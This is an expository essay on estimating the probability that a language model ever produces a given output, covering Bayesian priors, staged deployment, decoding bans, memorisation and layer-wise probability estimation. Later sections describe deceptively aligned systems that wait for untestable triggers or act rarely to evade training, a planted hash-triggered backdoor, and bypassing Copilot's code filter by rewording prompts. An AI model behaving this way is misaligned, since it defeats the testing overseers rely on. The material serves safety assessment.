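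Zhao and colleagues ask for three numbers. The first is $\theta$, the prior probability that the rate is exactly zero. The other two are a threshold rate $y$ and the prior probability $x$ that the true rate is $y$ or higher. That leaves a probability of $1-\theta-x$ for rates above zero but below $y$. After $n$ clean tests, the posterior probability of a zero rate is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + \int_{0^+}^{1}(1-p)^n f(p)\,dp},$$

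where $f$ describes how the prior spreads its probability over the non-zero rates, and $0^+$ means that the integral leaves out zero itself. The posterior is lowest when the integral is largest. Since $(1-p)^n$ falls as $p$ rises, the worst case has every non-zero rate as low as the stated beliefs permit. The probability $x$ then sits at $y$ itself, where a clean run has likelihood $(1-y)^n$. The probability $1-\theta-x$ sits just above zero, where a clean run is practically certain. The denominator becomes $\theta + (1-\theta-x) + x(1-y)^n$, and the lowest possible posterior is

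$$\theta^* = \frac{\theta}{1-x+(1-y)^n x}.$$

An assessor might be 90% sure that the rate is zero and give a 5% chance to rates of one in a thousand or more. After 10,000 clean tests, $(0.999)^{10{,}000}$ is about 0.000045, so the tests have practically ruled out the high rates, and $\theta^*$ is 0.947. Another 90,000 clean tests change it only in the sixth decimal place. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $\theta/(1-x)$, here $0.9/0.95$, and never exceeds it. The tests can't rule out the remaining 5%, which sits just above zero, because a rate of $10^{-30}$ would almost certainly produce the same clean runs as a rate of zero.

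Zhao and colleagues found this result disappointing and asked whether any reasonable person would hold such a prior. They thought people could sensibly give some probability to perfection but would rarely have a reason to single out a particular non-zero rate, so they replaced the two spikes with a smooth curve. As an illustration, they used the single-peaked curves in the beta family, a standard set of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The most pessimistic curve they found has the density $\alpha(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$ from the earlier example. The assessor believes that half of the probability given to non-zero rates lies above 0.001, so $(0.999)^\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha$ is about 693. Ten thousand clean tests then multiply the odds of perfection by $1 + 10{,}000/693$, or 15.4. The prior odds of 9 to 1 become 139 to 1, or a probability of 0.993.

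| Clean tests | Belief in a zero rate, worst case | Belief in a zero rate, smooth prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 99.9% |

Both columns are consistent with everything the assessor said. But after 10,000 tests, the remaining doubt is more than seven times as large in one as in the other, because they assume different beliefs about very low rates, which the assessor never specified. An assessor who ruled out all rates between zero and one in a thousand would be even more confident, reaching 99.9995% after the same tests, but Zhao and colleagues consider that belief unreasonable.

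Smoothness alone doesn't produce the improvement. Allowing beta curves that rise steeply towards zero and towards one gave a worst case of 94.8% after 10,000 tests, barely better than with the spikes. The gain came from excluding a concentration of probability just above zero. That exclusion may be sensible for ordinary software, but it is hard to defend for a language model, because softmax routinely gives absurd continuations tiny positive probabilities, so one would expect such a concentration. The pessimistic column is probably the better guide to whether an output is strictly impossible.

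### From "never" to a stated number of uses

An operator may not care whether the rate is zero or $10^{-30}$, since the output won't appear in either case. It is more useful to know the probability that the output won't appear during the next stretch of use. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the lowest value this probability can take when the assessor states only $\theta$.

They first proved that the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability on one non-zero rate $q$. Roughly speaking, if the probability were spread over several rates, a clean run would shift it towards the lower ones, which would improve the forecast. After $T$ clean tests, the chance of $F$ further clean uses is then

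$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{T+F}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{T}}.$$

If $q$ is very high, the tests would have exposed it, and if it is very low, it won't cause trouble in the next $F$ uses either. The worst value lies in between. When the future period is as long as the past one, one can write $u$ for $(1-q)^T$ and set the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero. This gives $u = \sqrt\theta/(1+\sqrt\theta)$, and the lowest possible confidence is

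$$\frac{2\sqrt\theta}{1+\sqrt\theta}.$$

Someone who starts out 90% confident that the output will never occur ($\theta = 0.9$) can be at least 97.4% confident, after a test in which it doesn't appear, that it won't appear in an equally long period afterwards. Someone who starts at 50% can still be at least 83% confident, whereas Laplace's rule gave only even odds.

With longer periods, the effect of the tests fades. These are the lowest possible values for $\theta = 0.9$:

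| Future uses for each clean test | Confidence that all of them are clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 92.7% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.001% |

The last row corresponds to 10,000 tests followed by a billion uses. In the worst case, the tests add about a thousandth of a percentage point to the 90% the assessor started with. This worst case arises when the output's rate is about one in 86 million. At that rate, the output would almost never appear in 10,000 tests but would occur about twelve times in a billion uses.

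A more pessimistic prior doesn't necessarily make this calculation safer. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of an assessor who assumes that, if a program is faulty, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This implies that a faulty program would fail half the time on average, which looks very cautious before testing. But a program that bad would fail at once, so a short run without failures nearly eliminates the faulty hypotheses and sharply raises confidence that the program will never fail. The flat prior earlier in this section took someone from 1% to 99% in the same way.

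Bishop and colleagues compare how many miles of testing a self-driving car needs with and without a strong prior. By the standard calculation, which uses no prior, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that the car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that driver needs 69 million. The prior cuts the driving by three-quarters, but 69 million miles is still an enormous amount, and the assessor has to justify the 90% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests getting part of that justification from separate safety systems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

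### Releasing a system in stages

Clean tests best support forecasts over a period of similar length, so an operator can start with limited use and expand as the clean record grows. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, believe this explains how aircraft software certification works. Flight tests might cover a thousand flights, too few to support a forecast for the $10^8$ to $10^9$ flights that all the aircraft of one type may make in their lifetime. But at certification, regulators only need confidence in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a software failure, they become evidence for the next few months with a larger fleet.

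Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory to be checked. They proposed asking certifiers how many out of a hundred systems that had met a given set of standards would ever fail in the relevant way, and comparing the answers with the record of systems in service.

Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a method for planning the release of self-driving vehicles. They define a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. With a mass at zero of 0.92 and a target of 95%, the horizon is five times the operation completed so far. A fleet of constant size that has run for one year without a mishap can therefore count on the next five. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, future operation accumulates faster than past operation did, and the horizon shrinks to

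$$\sqrt{5+1} - 1 \approx 1.45$$

times the period since production began. After one clean year, confidence extends about another year and five months. In one of their examples, a fourfold increase in production cut the horizon at once from 7.2 years to 4.5, and it took three further clean years to recover.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Starting from 10,000 clean tests, an operator with the same prior and the same target could allow 50,000 uses, then 300,000 more, and so on, multiplying the total by six at each stage. Seven stages would take the total past a billion. Before the first stage, though, the chance that all seven will be clean is only guaranteed to be at least about 92%, because each stage's 95% applies only if the earlier stages were clean.

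Stages may let an operator discover a bad rate sooner, though they can't make an output less likely on any single use. If the true rate were one in a million, the output would have nearly a 90% chance of occurring at least once by the end of the third stage, after about two million uses. The operator could stop there, with perhaps two occurrences instead of the thousand expected over a billion uses. This depends on someone checking the answers closely enough to notice. At the volume ChatGPT had reached by mid-2025, all seven stages would take little more than a day, so the operator would have to deliberately limit use at each stage.

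A single occurrence of the output also ends this kind of argument. The output could not occur if its rate were zero, so the probability of a zero rate falls to zero, however high it was before. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the method, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product after one design failure and look for the cause. The repaired product counts as a new one and needs its own prior. Following this practice is harder with a language model, because retraining it to remove one output can change others.

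Frequent updates weaken the argument even if no failure occurs. Bishop and colleagues assume that the failure rate stays the same between the period of evidence and the period of the forecast. They expect this to be reasonable for a vehicle doing a fixed job in a mine, but not for passenger cars whose makers keep changing the software. A change of setting causes a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an assessor with 80% prior confidence in the vehicle and 90% confidence that a new driving environment is no harder than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment, confidence is 84.4%. Adding a thousand failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The assessor's confidence that the old evidence carries over limits its value, however much of it there is.

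Some safety engineers object to any staged release justified this way. The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argued that relying on a "probably perfect" system while evidence accumulates exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased software updates have the same problem. It recommended building confidence in the safety case, meaning the structured argument for why the vehicle is safe, rather than in the mileage. The objection is serious because the early stages depend most on the prior, and the people who bear the extra risk had no say in choosing it. If the assessor's 90% prior should have been 50%, the guaranteed confidence for an equally long period falls from 97% to 83%.

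### When a clean run casts doubt on the tests

Clean tests have not lowered confidence in the cases so far, but they can if the assessor has some doubt that the tests were independent. A familiar reason for doubt is that the prompts were built from the same template. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives others, such as tests that are unusually easy or a checker that fails to recognise failures.

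Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate $p$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda$ equals $p$, the tests are independent. If $\lambda$ is higher than $p$, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case $\lambda = 1$, the first result repeats forever. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the first test. If it passes, it will pass every later test too, so a million clean results provide no more information than one.

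Salako and Zhao considered assessors with smooth priors who gave a 5% chance to clustering of this kind, and calculated the lowest confidence they could have that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. Clean tests at first raised this confidence almost as fast as they would have under independence, but it then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero. Independent tests with any fixed non-zero failure rate will eventually produce a failure, so each clean result makes that explanation less likely, while no number of clean results counts against the explanation that the tests are stuck. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that failures are more evenly spaced than chance would make them, had no noticeable effect.

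Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found the same effect for a component that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's driving. Worst-case confidence in the component rose with the first failure-free decisions but later fell to zero whenever the assessor was not certain of independence. The fall began later when the assessor started with more trust in independence and in the component.

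A mass at zero prevents the collapse. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao considered a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor believed to be fault-free with probability $\theta$. After a very long clean run, two explanations survive in the worst case. Either the system has no faults, or its failure rate is at the limit $b$ and the tests are stuck. If the prior probability of clustering is $\phi$, confidence that the rate is below $b$ levels off at

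$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\phi}.$$

They set $\theta$ at 0.7 and $b$ at one in 10,000. If $\phi$ is 5%, the ceiling is about 93%, and only a different kind of evidence can raise it.

A prior belief in "never" fully protects against this fall in confidence only if it means a rate of exactly zero. When Salako and Zhao instead assumed a belief that the rate was at most one in 100,000, worst-case confidence eventually fell again. For a language model sampled from its full softmax distribution, the belief is usually that the rate is tiny but not zero. The fall begins only when the number of tests is large compared with one over the believed rate, so someone who believes in a rate of $10^{-12}$ would need more than a trillion tests to see it, while someone whose "never" means one in a million could see it after a few million.

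Salako and Zhao also found cases in which a few scattered failures justify more confidence than none, because they show that the tests aren't stuck on one result. A tester trying to support "never" can't use failures this way, since one genuine occurrence refutes the claim. But the tester can mix known examples of the output into the answers and check whether the judge flags them, which at least rules out a judge that can't recognize the output at all.

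## Reasons for thinking an output impossible or extremely rare

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that an output will never occur can use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how sure to be after the tests, but the method doesn't supply the initial 90%. The reasons for such a figure vary a lot in quality. A few amount to a proof about one exact string, while others are little more than an expectation that the future will resemble the past.

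### What the decoder can rule out

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, but it can be very small. If a token's logit is 30 below that of the most likely token, then at temperature 1 it is $e^{-30}$ times as likely, or about $10^{-13}$. Seeing it once would take around ten trillion draws at that step. However, these small probabilities add up across tokens and steps. If 100,000 tokens all had logits 30 below the highest, the chance of drawing any of them would be about $10^{-8}$ per step and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ over a 200-token answer, so roughly 2,000 answers in a billion would contain one.

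Truncation replaces such probabilities with exact zeros. Besides top-k and top-p, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes epsilon sampling, which drops tokens below a fixed probability, and min-p sampling, which drops tokens whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is a tenth, every token more than $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ logits below the most likely one gets a probability of zero at temperature 1. As with top-k and top-p, a token excluded after one text may still be sampled after another.

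A ban on a particular string is much more reliable, because the software can enforce it after any text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a decoder that enforces such bans to stop models from copying their training data. Before adding a token, the program checks whether the token would complete a ten-token run on a list of runs common in the training data. If it would, the program sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a match that isn't there but never misses a real one, so no prompt can make the decoder output a listed run.

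The decoder blocked exact matches but still let the content through. The models changed a spelling or some spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", and continued the passage. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which offered an option to block suggestions that match public code. With the option on, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake, but it wrote out the whole function when the prompt put a comment sign in front of each line or gave the variables French names.

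Blocking one wording can even make the others more likely. Suppose a model is about to reveal a door code. It puts 97% of its probability on a token that starts the banned form, "4821", and 3% on tokens that start other versions, such as "four, eight, two, one". When the decoder removes the token that starts "4821", it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so each of the other versions becomes about 33 times as likely.

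A guarantee about wording is enough if the wording itself causes the harm. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) offers one for long verbatim quotes from copyrighted sources, which its method finds with a Bloom filter and rewrites. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a second model, trained only on permissively licensed text, instead of a list of strings. It keeps a model trained on risky data within a set distance of the second model, which limits how far whole passages can depart from what the second model would write. This limit is useful for other outputs only if there are good reasons to think the second model wouldn't produce them either. Filters based on meaning can catch paraphrases, but they make errors, so they can support a claim of a low rate but never of exactly zero. All these protections are in the software around the model, so anyone who runs the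 model without that software loses them.

### Counting the alternatives

A random password is about as safe from guessing as the secret dice rolls described earlier, and the reason can be stated exactly. Suppose a program picks a 20-character password at random from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard. There are $M = 95^{20}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{39}$, possible passwords. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that a model, given some prompt, answers with the candidate $s$. If the password had no influence on the model or on the prompt, the chance that the answer matches it is

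$$\sum_s \frac{1}{M}\,q(s) \le \frac{1}{M},$$

since the values of $q(s)$ add up to at most 1. That is about $3 \times 10^{-40}$ per attempt, and $3 \times 10^{-31}$ for a billion attempts. The model's abilities drop out of the calculation. A better model, a higher temperature or a prompt written by an expert attacker would leave the bound where it is. Few arguments about language models are this strong.

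This reasoning holds only if the password has had no influence on the model or the prompt. If a user pastes in a configuration file that contains the password and asks for a tidier version, the model will probably print the password, even if it never appeared in training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It reproduced both kinds equally often. So changing only the prompt can raise an output's probability from $10^{-40}$ to nearly 1.

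The training data can also contain the password. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence with a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the combined text. Given the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the network supplied the other six. In another experiment they inserted a random nine-digit number, and the trained model ranked it first among all one billion possibilities, with a probability of at least one in 25,000. The second-ranked number, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less likely.

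Models can't always recall a secret from their training data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents containing secret codes. If the code was visible in the training input, the models learned to copy it, and could fail to produce it when the input no longer contained it, even after many repetitions. If the code was hidden and the model had to predict it from the surrounding text, later recall could become reliable. In one run, many codes were recoverable after four appearances. An auditor who tests only the first kind of document could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't retain secrets.

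The password must also be truly random. People tend to choose variations on familiar passwords, and in *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark for password-guessing models, two of the models guessed close to 40% and 50% of the rare passwords. Passwords written by language models are worse. In Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6 for a password produced the same 16-character string 18 times. If all strings of that length were equally likely, each would have a chance of about one in $10^{31}$, and standard strength checkers rated a password of this kind as excellent. At the maximum allowed temperature, the same string still appeared twice in ten further requests. Irregular also found that coding agents put passwords they had made up into configuration files, where a developer might assume they were random.

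Counting possible strings gives badly wrong probabilities for ordinary prose, because a model's choices are far from uniform. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniformly random guess at the next ten tokens would be right once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Cooper and colleagues gave a version of OLMo 2 the openings of passages from Wikipedia entries newer than its training data, and greedy decoding reproduced the next ten tokens exactly about 1.8% of the time.

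For books published after its training, Llama 3.1 70B gave the most likely 50-token passages probabilities between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, given the 50 tokens before them. These are far higher than the $10^{-250}$ suggested by counting possible 50-token sequences, but even at $10^{-21}$, it would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. *The Da Vinci Code*, by contrast, was in the training data, and about 12% of the book consists of passages that have at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. The prior against a model producing a particular long passage of unseen prose can therefore be very strong, but it should be based on the model's probabilities for comparable unseen prose rather than on the size of its vocabulary.

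### What training leaves in the tail

Someone may expect an output never to appear because the training data contained nothing like it. Training does push probability towards the kinds of text in the data, but it exerts very little pressure on outputs that are already rare. In standard training, the loss for a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose a model spends a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability on nonsense, and every real text loses the same proportion. The loss on each real text then rises by

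$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon.$$

If one in a million of a model's texts is nonsense, its loss rises by about 0.000001, while the loss for a single sentence is typically in the tens. A difference this small would hardly affect training, but a billion answers from the model would include about a thousand pieces of nonsense.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how models distribute this probability. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose sentence probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

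The new models underestimated the probability of most of the fresh sentences, and they underestimated rarer sentences proportionally more. Some underestimation is mathematically unavoidable. For sentences drawn from the true distribution, any imperfect model's log probabilities will be lower on average than the true ones. The more informative results are that the error grew with rarity and that it persisted despite training on 30 million sentences, falling at first and then levelling off.

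The models had moved the missing probability from unusual but well-formed sentences to ill-formed ones, rather than to common ones. LeBrun and colleagues found this by damaging the test sentences one token at a time, with up to 30 swaps, deletions, insertions or replacements. The models' estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more. So something rare in the training data may be rarer or more common in the model's output, depending partly on whether it is well-formed. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and LeBrun and colleagues warn that their artificial language was probably less structured than a real one.

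Later work suggests that the excess of ill-formed text depends on the training method and is fairly easy to remove by truncation. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) found that the overestimation grew with the length of the text under standard training, but stayed almost constant under an objective that weights each position in the text separately. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, traced some of the error to the softmax bottleneck, a limit on which probability distributions a network's final layer can express. They proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero probability in the true language. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) likewise suggests that most tokens that don't belong are in the low-probability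 tail, where truncation removes them.

This supports a strong prior against gibberish from a model with sensible sampling settings. It gives no reason to rule out a fluent insult or a well-written recipe for poison, because both have a non-zero probability in real language.

Developers can also train away an unwanted behaviour by finding examples of it and adjusting the model until it stops producing them. This gives direct evidence only about behaviours common enough to find. If training samples a million answers, an output with a rate of $10^{-9}$ has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among them, so training will very likely never target it directly. Its rate may still fall, since training against one insult usually affects others, but that effect needs a separate argument. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that users may try inputs the developers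 never considered, or put more resources into the search than the developers did.

### The record of earlier models

If five earlier versions of a model never produced an output, it's natural to expect that the sixth won't either. Littlewood and Strigini examined this argument for conventional software. A forecast based on earlier products can be wrong because the record is short or because the new product isn't similar enough to the old ones. Assessing the second risk requires a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and they found that none existed. They asked, for example, whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out the pilot's commands in flight. The same company might build both using the same methods, but nobody could say how similar that made them.

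Even if a new model is similar to earlier versions, their record supports only modest confidence. Littlewood and Strigini treated each product as an independent trial and applied Laplace's rule, which gives the sixth version about an 86% chance of being good after five good ones, and the next about 95% after 20. Both figures hold only if the earlier versions would never have produced the output. Successive language models also often share training data, so their records aren't independent.

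Engineers in other fields deal with this by changing one part at a time and leaving each version in service long enough to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini accept reasoning from such a record only if the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. Retraining a language model typically changes a very large number of parameters at once, and nobody can trace what each change does.

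Models that seem similar can differ in what they memorise. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly identical accuracy with different training settings, and the models differed significantly in how strongly they memorised an inserted phrase. Ippolito and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 that were reportedly the same size. One was much more likely than the other to continue a famous text from memory when given a prompt with all its spaces doubled. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the other secret codes in its training data. Codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when some of the others appeared up to 64 times, but no detectable trace when every code appeared twice. Ordinary benchmarks might not reveal these differences to a developer.

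The record of earlier models is most useful when the old and new systems share the component that prevents the output. For example, if the same string filter checks the outputs of both models, its record with the old model largely applies to the new one. It is much harder to tell whether the new model will avoid the output if the old one did so only because it tended to be polite.

### Outputs too intricate to be accidents

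Some outputs would require so many things to go wrong together that producing one by accident seems impossible. A working plan for sabotaging a power grid might require twenty specific choices. If a model with no such purpose had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of making each choice, it would make all twenty once in $10^{40}$ attempts on average. The Alignment Research Center uses this kind of reasoning about an imagined engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. It argues that catastrophic actions are highly complex, so a system won't take them by chance.

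The argument excludes accidents but not deliberate action. If a system is trying to bring about the result, its twenty choices have a common cause, and multiplying their separate probabilities no longer makes sense. Let $a$ be the probability that the system has such an aim, and $r$ the chance that it acts on the aim in a given use. The probability of the plan in that use is then roughly

$$(1-a) \times 10^{-40} + a \times r.$$

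If $a$ is one in a million and $r$ is one in a hundred, this comes to $10^{-8}$. The first term, which is the whole complexity argument, is 32 orders of magnitude smaller, so it has no practical effect on the answer. Confidence that the plan will never appear therefore depends on $a$ being tiny, and the plan's complexity gives no information about the size of $a$.

Tests may give little information about a deceptively aligned system, meaning one that has harmful goals but behaves well while it suspects that it is in training. The Alignment Research Center describes how such a system might wait for an opportunity that testers can't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. It might also act at random with a fixed probability, low enough to get through training but high enough to succeed eventually over a long period of use. However, the Center concludes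 that even a rough estimate of the rate of harmful behavior might be enough to tell a deceptive system from a harmless one, because deliberate action would raise that rate far above the accidental rate.

The model can produce a complex harmful output without an aim of its own if the user has one. A user can paste in most of a harmful plan and ask for the remaining step, and the prompt then supplies nearly all of the complexity. The training data can supply it too. Llama 3.1 readily produces many 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, though each is an extremely specific sequence. Many other harmful outputs are simple. A wrong dose of medicine or a command that deletes a database takes only a few tokens, and a model could easily write either by mistake.

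### Which reasons survive a new prompt

Testers choose their prompts and users later choose different ones, so a reason for "never" is worth more if it doesn't depend on the prompt. By that standard the order is roughly as follows, from the most robust to the least:

| Reason for expecting "never" | Prompts for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The decoder blocks an exact string | All prompts, but only for that string |
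| The output is a random secret absent from the training data | All prompts that carry no information about the secret |
| The output is too intricate to arise by accident | Prompts that neither ask for the output nor supply much of it, if the model has no aim of its own to produce it |
| Training data lacked the output, or training removed it | Mainly prompts like those in training |
| Earlier models never produced it | Mainly prompts like those earlier users sent, if the models are alike in the relevant way |
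| Truncation gave one of its tokens a probability of zero | The prompt for which someone checked, with the same text generated up to that token |

Whether training is a stronger reason than the record of earlier models is debatable. A model that has answered billions of real questions has met a wider range of prompts than most training exercises include, and for everyday use its successor's developers may reasonably trust that record more. Training ranks higher here because it offers a mechanism, so an assessor can ask whether that mechanism applies to a new prompt. The two most robust reasons apply to exact strings. For a whole class of outputs, such as cruelty to a grieving customer, an assessor usually has to rely on training and the record of earlier models, which are among the reasons most likely to fail when the prompt changes.

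## Deducing a small probability from a model's internal structure

Training methods and the record of earlier models are indirect evidence about what a network will do. But anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can follow every step of its calculations and might be able to work out from them how often an output occurs. The Alignment Research Center has pursued this idea since at least 2022. Its researchers use the term "low probability estimation" for computing the probability of a defined output property that random sampling would almost never show.

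### Estimating what nobody can find

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, a procedure that quickly turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a chosen string to a text that produces it. Suppose a model behaves well unless the SHA-256 hash of its prompt equals one particular string, in which case it does something terrible. Testers will never find a prompt that sets it off, but they can easily estimate how often a random prompt would. The bits of a hash behave like separate coin flips, so the estimate is

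$$2^{-256} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{-78}.$$

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's research, Hilton (2025) uses hash functions as a case where searching for bad inputs fails. The probability can still be estimated by assuming that the hash behaves randomly. Anyone can check that assumption on easier questions, such as whether about one text in 256 has a hash that starts with eight zeros, as it should. Hilton adds that testers might give an estimation program the definition of a population of prompts, such as all texts whose hash starts with a very long run of zeros, without being able to produce any of those prompts.

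The figure of about $10^{-77}$ is an expectation, and the true rate may be quite different. With a million equally likely prompts, the true rate is zero if none of them triggers the behaviour and at least one in a million otherwise. The estimate averages over these possibilities for someone who can't tell which is true. In that respect it works like a prior, though it comes from the function's structure rather than from intuition.

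Whether this estimate is accurate also depends on how somebody chose the string. An attacker could pick a secret phrase, compute its hash and build that hash into the model. An inspector who found the check and treated the string as random would still estimate $2^{-256}$, while the attacker could trigger the behaviour at will. The Center recognises the same difficulty with trained networks, where treating the weights as random would give terrible estimates because training selects them for particular effects. It hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and revise it throughout training, using the same information that shaped the weights.

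### Multiplying probabilities

Treating the bits of a hash as separate coin flips applies the presumption of independence, the practice of treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to think they are related. The Center illustrates it with logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", where a formula is true only if every clause is true. If each variable is randomly set to true or false, a clause with three different variables is true with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, a formula with $C$ clauses is true with probability $(7/8)^C$.

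For one of the Center's examples, with three clauses and five variables, this multiplication gives 67%. In fact, 20 of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the formula, or 62.5%. Because of the variables the clauses share, no assignment can make two of them false at once, so more assignments fail than independence would suggest. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate, and the Center describes several methods that account for more of a formula's structure than simple multiplication.

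With rare outputs, the potential savings are enormous. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Seeing it by chance would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the three separate probabilities takes only about three million. (That is a bare minimum, since a million samples would contain each condition only once on average. Pinning each probability down to within about 10% would take around a hundred million.)

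Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to forge convincing newspapers from 2032, because they don't know who will be president or what else will have changed. But they could fill in those details at random and have an estimation program examine the model's internals. The program might find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and a connection that triggers the bad behaviour when all three are active. It could then estimate the probability of the behaviour even if no test prompt had activated all three at once.

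Multiplying the probabilities is reasonable for these test prompts, because the testers choose each detail separately. It would be a very bad way to predict what happens in 2032, because the year is a common cause of all three conditions, and every real newspaper will have all three details right at once.

Even an extremely rare common cause can ruin the estimate. Let $c$ be the probability that some shared cause makes all three conditions hold, and $q$ the probability that each one holds independently when the shared cause is absent. The probability of the catastrophe is then

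$$c + (1-c)\,q^3.$$

The following table keeps the overall probability of each condition at one in a million and varies $c$:

| Probability of the common cause | Probability of the catastrophe | How far $10^{-18}$ falls short | Average occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-18}$ | Correct | $10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | A million times too low | 0.001 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | Ten billion times too low | 10 |
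| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | A trillion times too low | 1,000 |

A tester who measured each condition separately would get one in a million in every row. With $c = 10^{-8}$, the common cause accounts for only 1% of the times that any one condition holds. Sampling the conditions together wouldn't help much either, since the tester would need around a hundred million samples to see all three hold once. So an estimate of $10^{-18}$ is only as reliable as the argument for ruling out shared causes, and measuring the three probabilities more precisely doesn't strengthen that argument. The claim that some harmful outputs are too intricate to happen by accident also depends on ruling out shared causes.

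### Following a distribution through the layers

A real network rarely offers three tidy conditions to multiply, so the Center looked for a procedure that works on any network. It calls one candidate layer-by-layer activation modelling. A network transforms its input in a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer produces are its activations. If the prompts are random, the activations are random too. The procedure approximates their distribution at each layer without running the network on any particular prompt:

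1. Combine the model and a detector for the unwanted output into one large network whose final result is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a family of distributions simple enough to describe with a manageable set of numbers.
3. Describe the input distribution with a member of that family.
4. Work out what the next layer would do to that distribution, and replace the result with the closest member of the family.
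5. Repeat until the last layer, then read off the probability of a 1.

In the Gaussian version, the family consists of multivariate normal distributions, which generalise the bell curve to many quantities at once. A mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe each one completely. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the result is still exactly Gaussian, with

$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W\Sigma W^{\top}.$$

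Networks also apply non-linear functions, such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is no longer Gaussian, so the procedure substitutes a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If the last step compares a single number with a threshold, the estimated probability is the area under the bell curve beyond that threshold. For a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, this is about $10^{-9}$.

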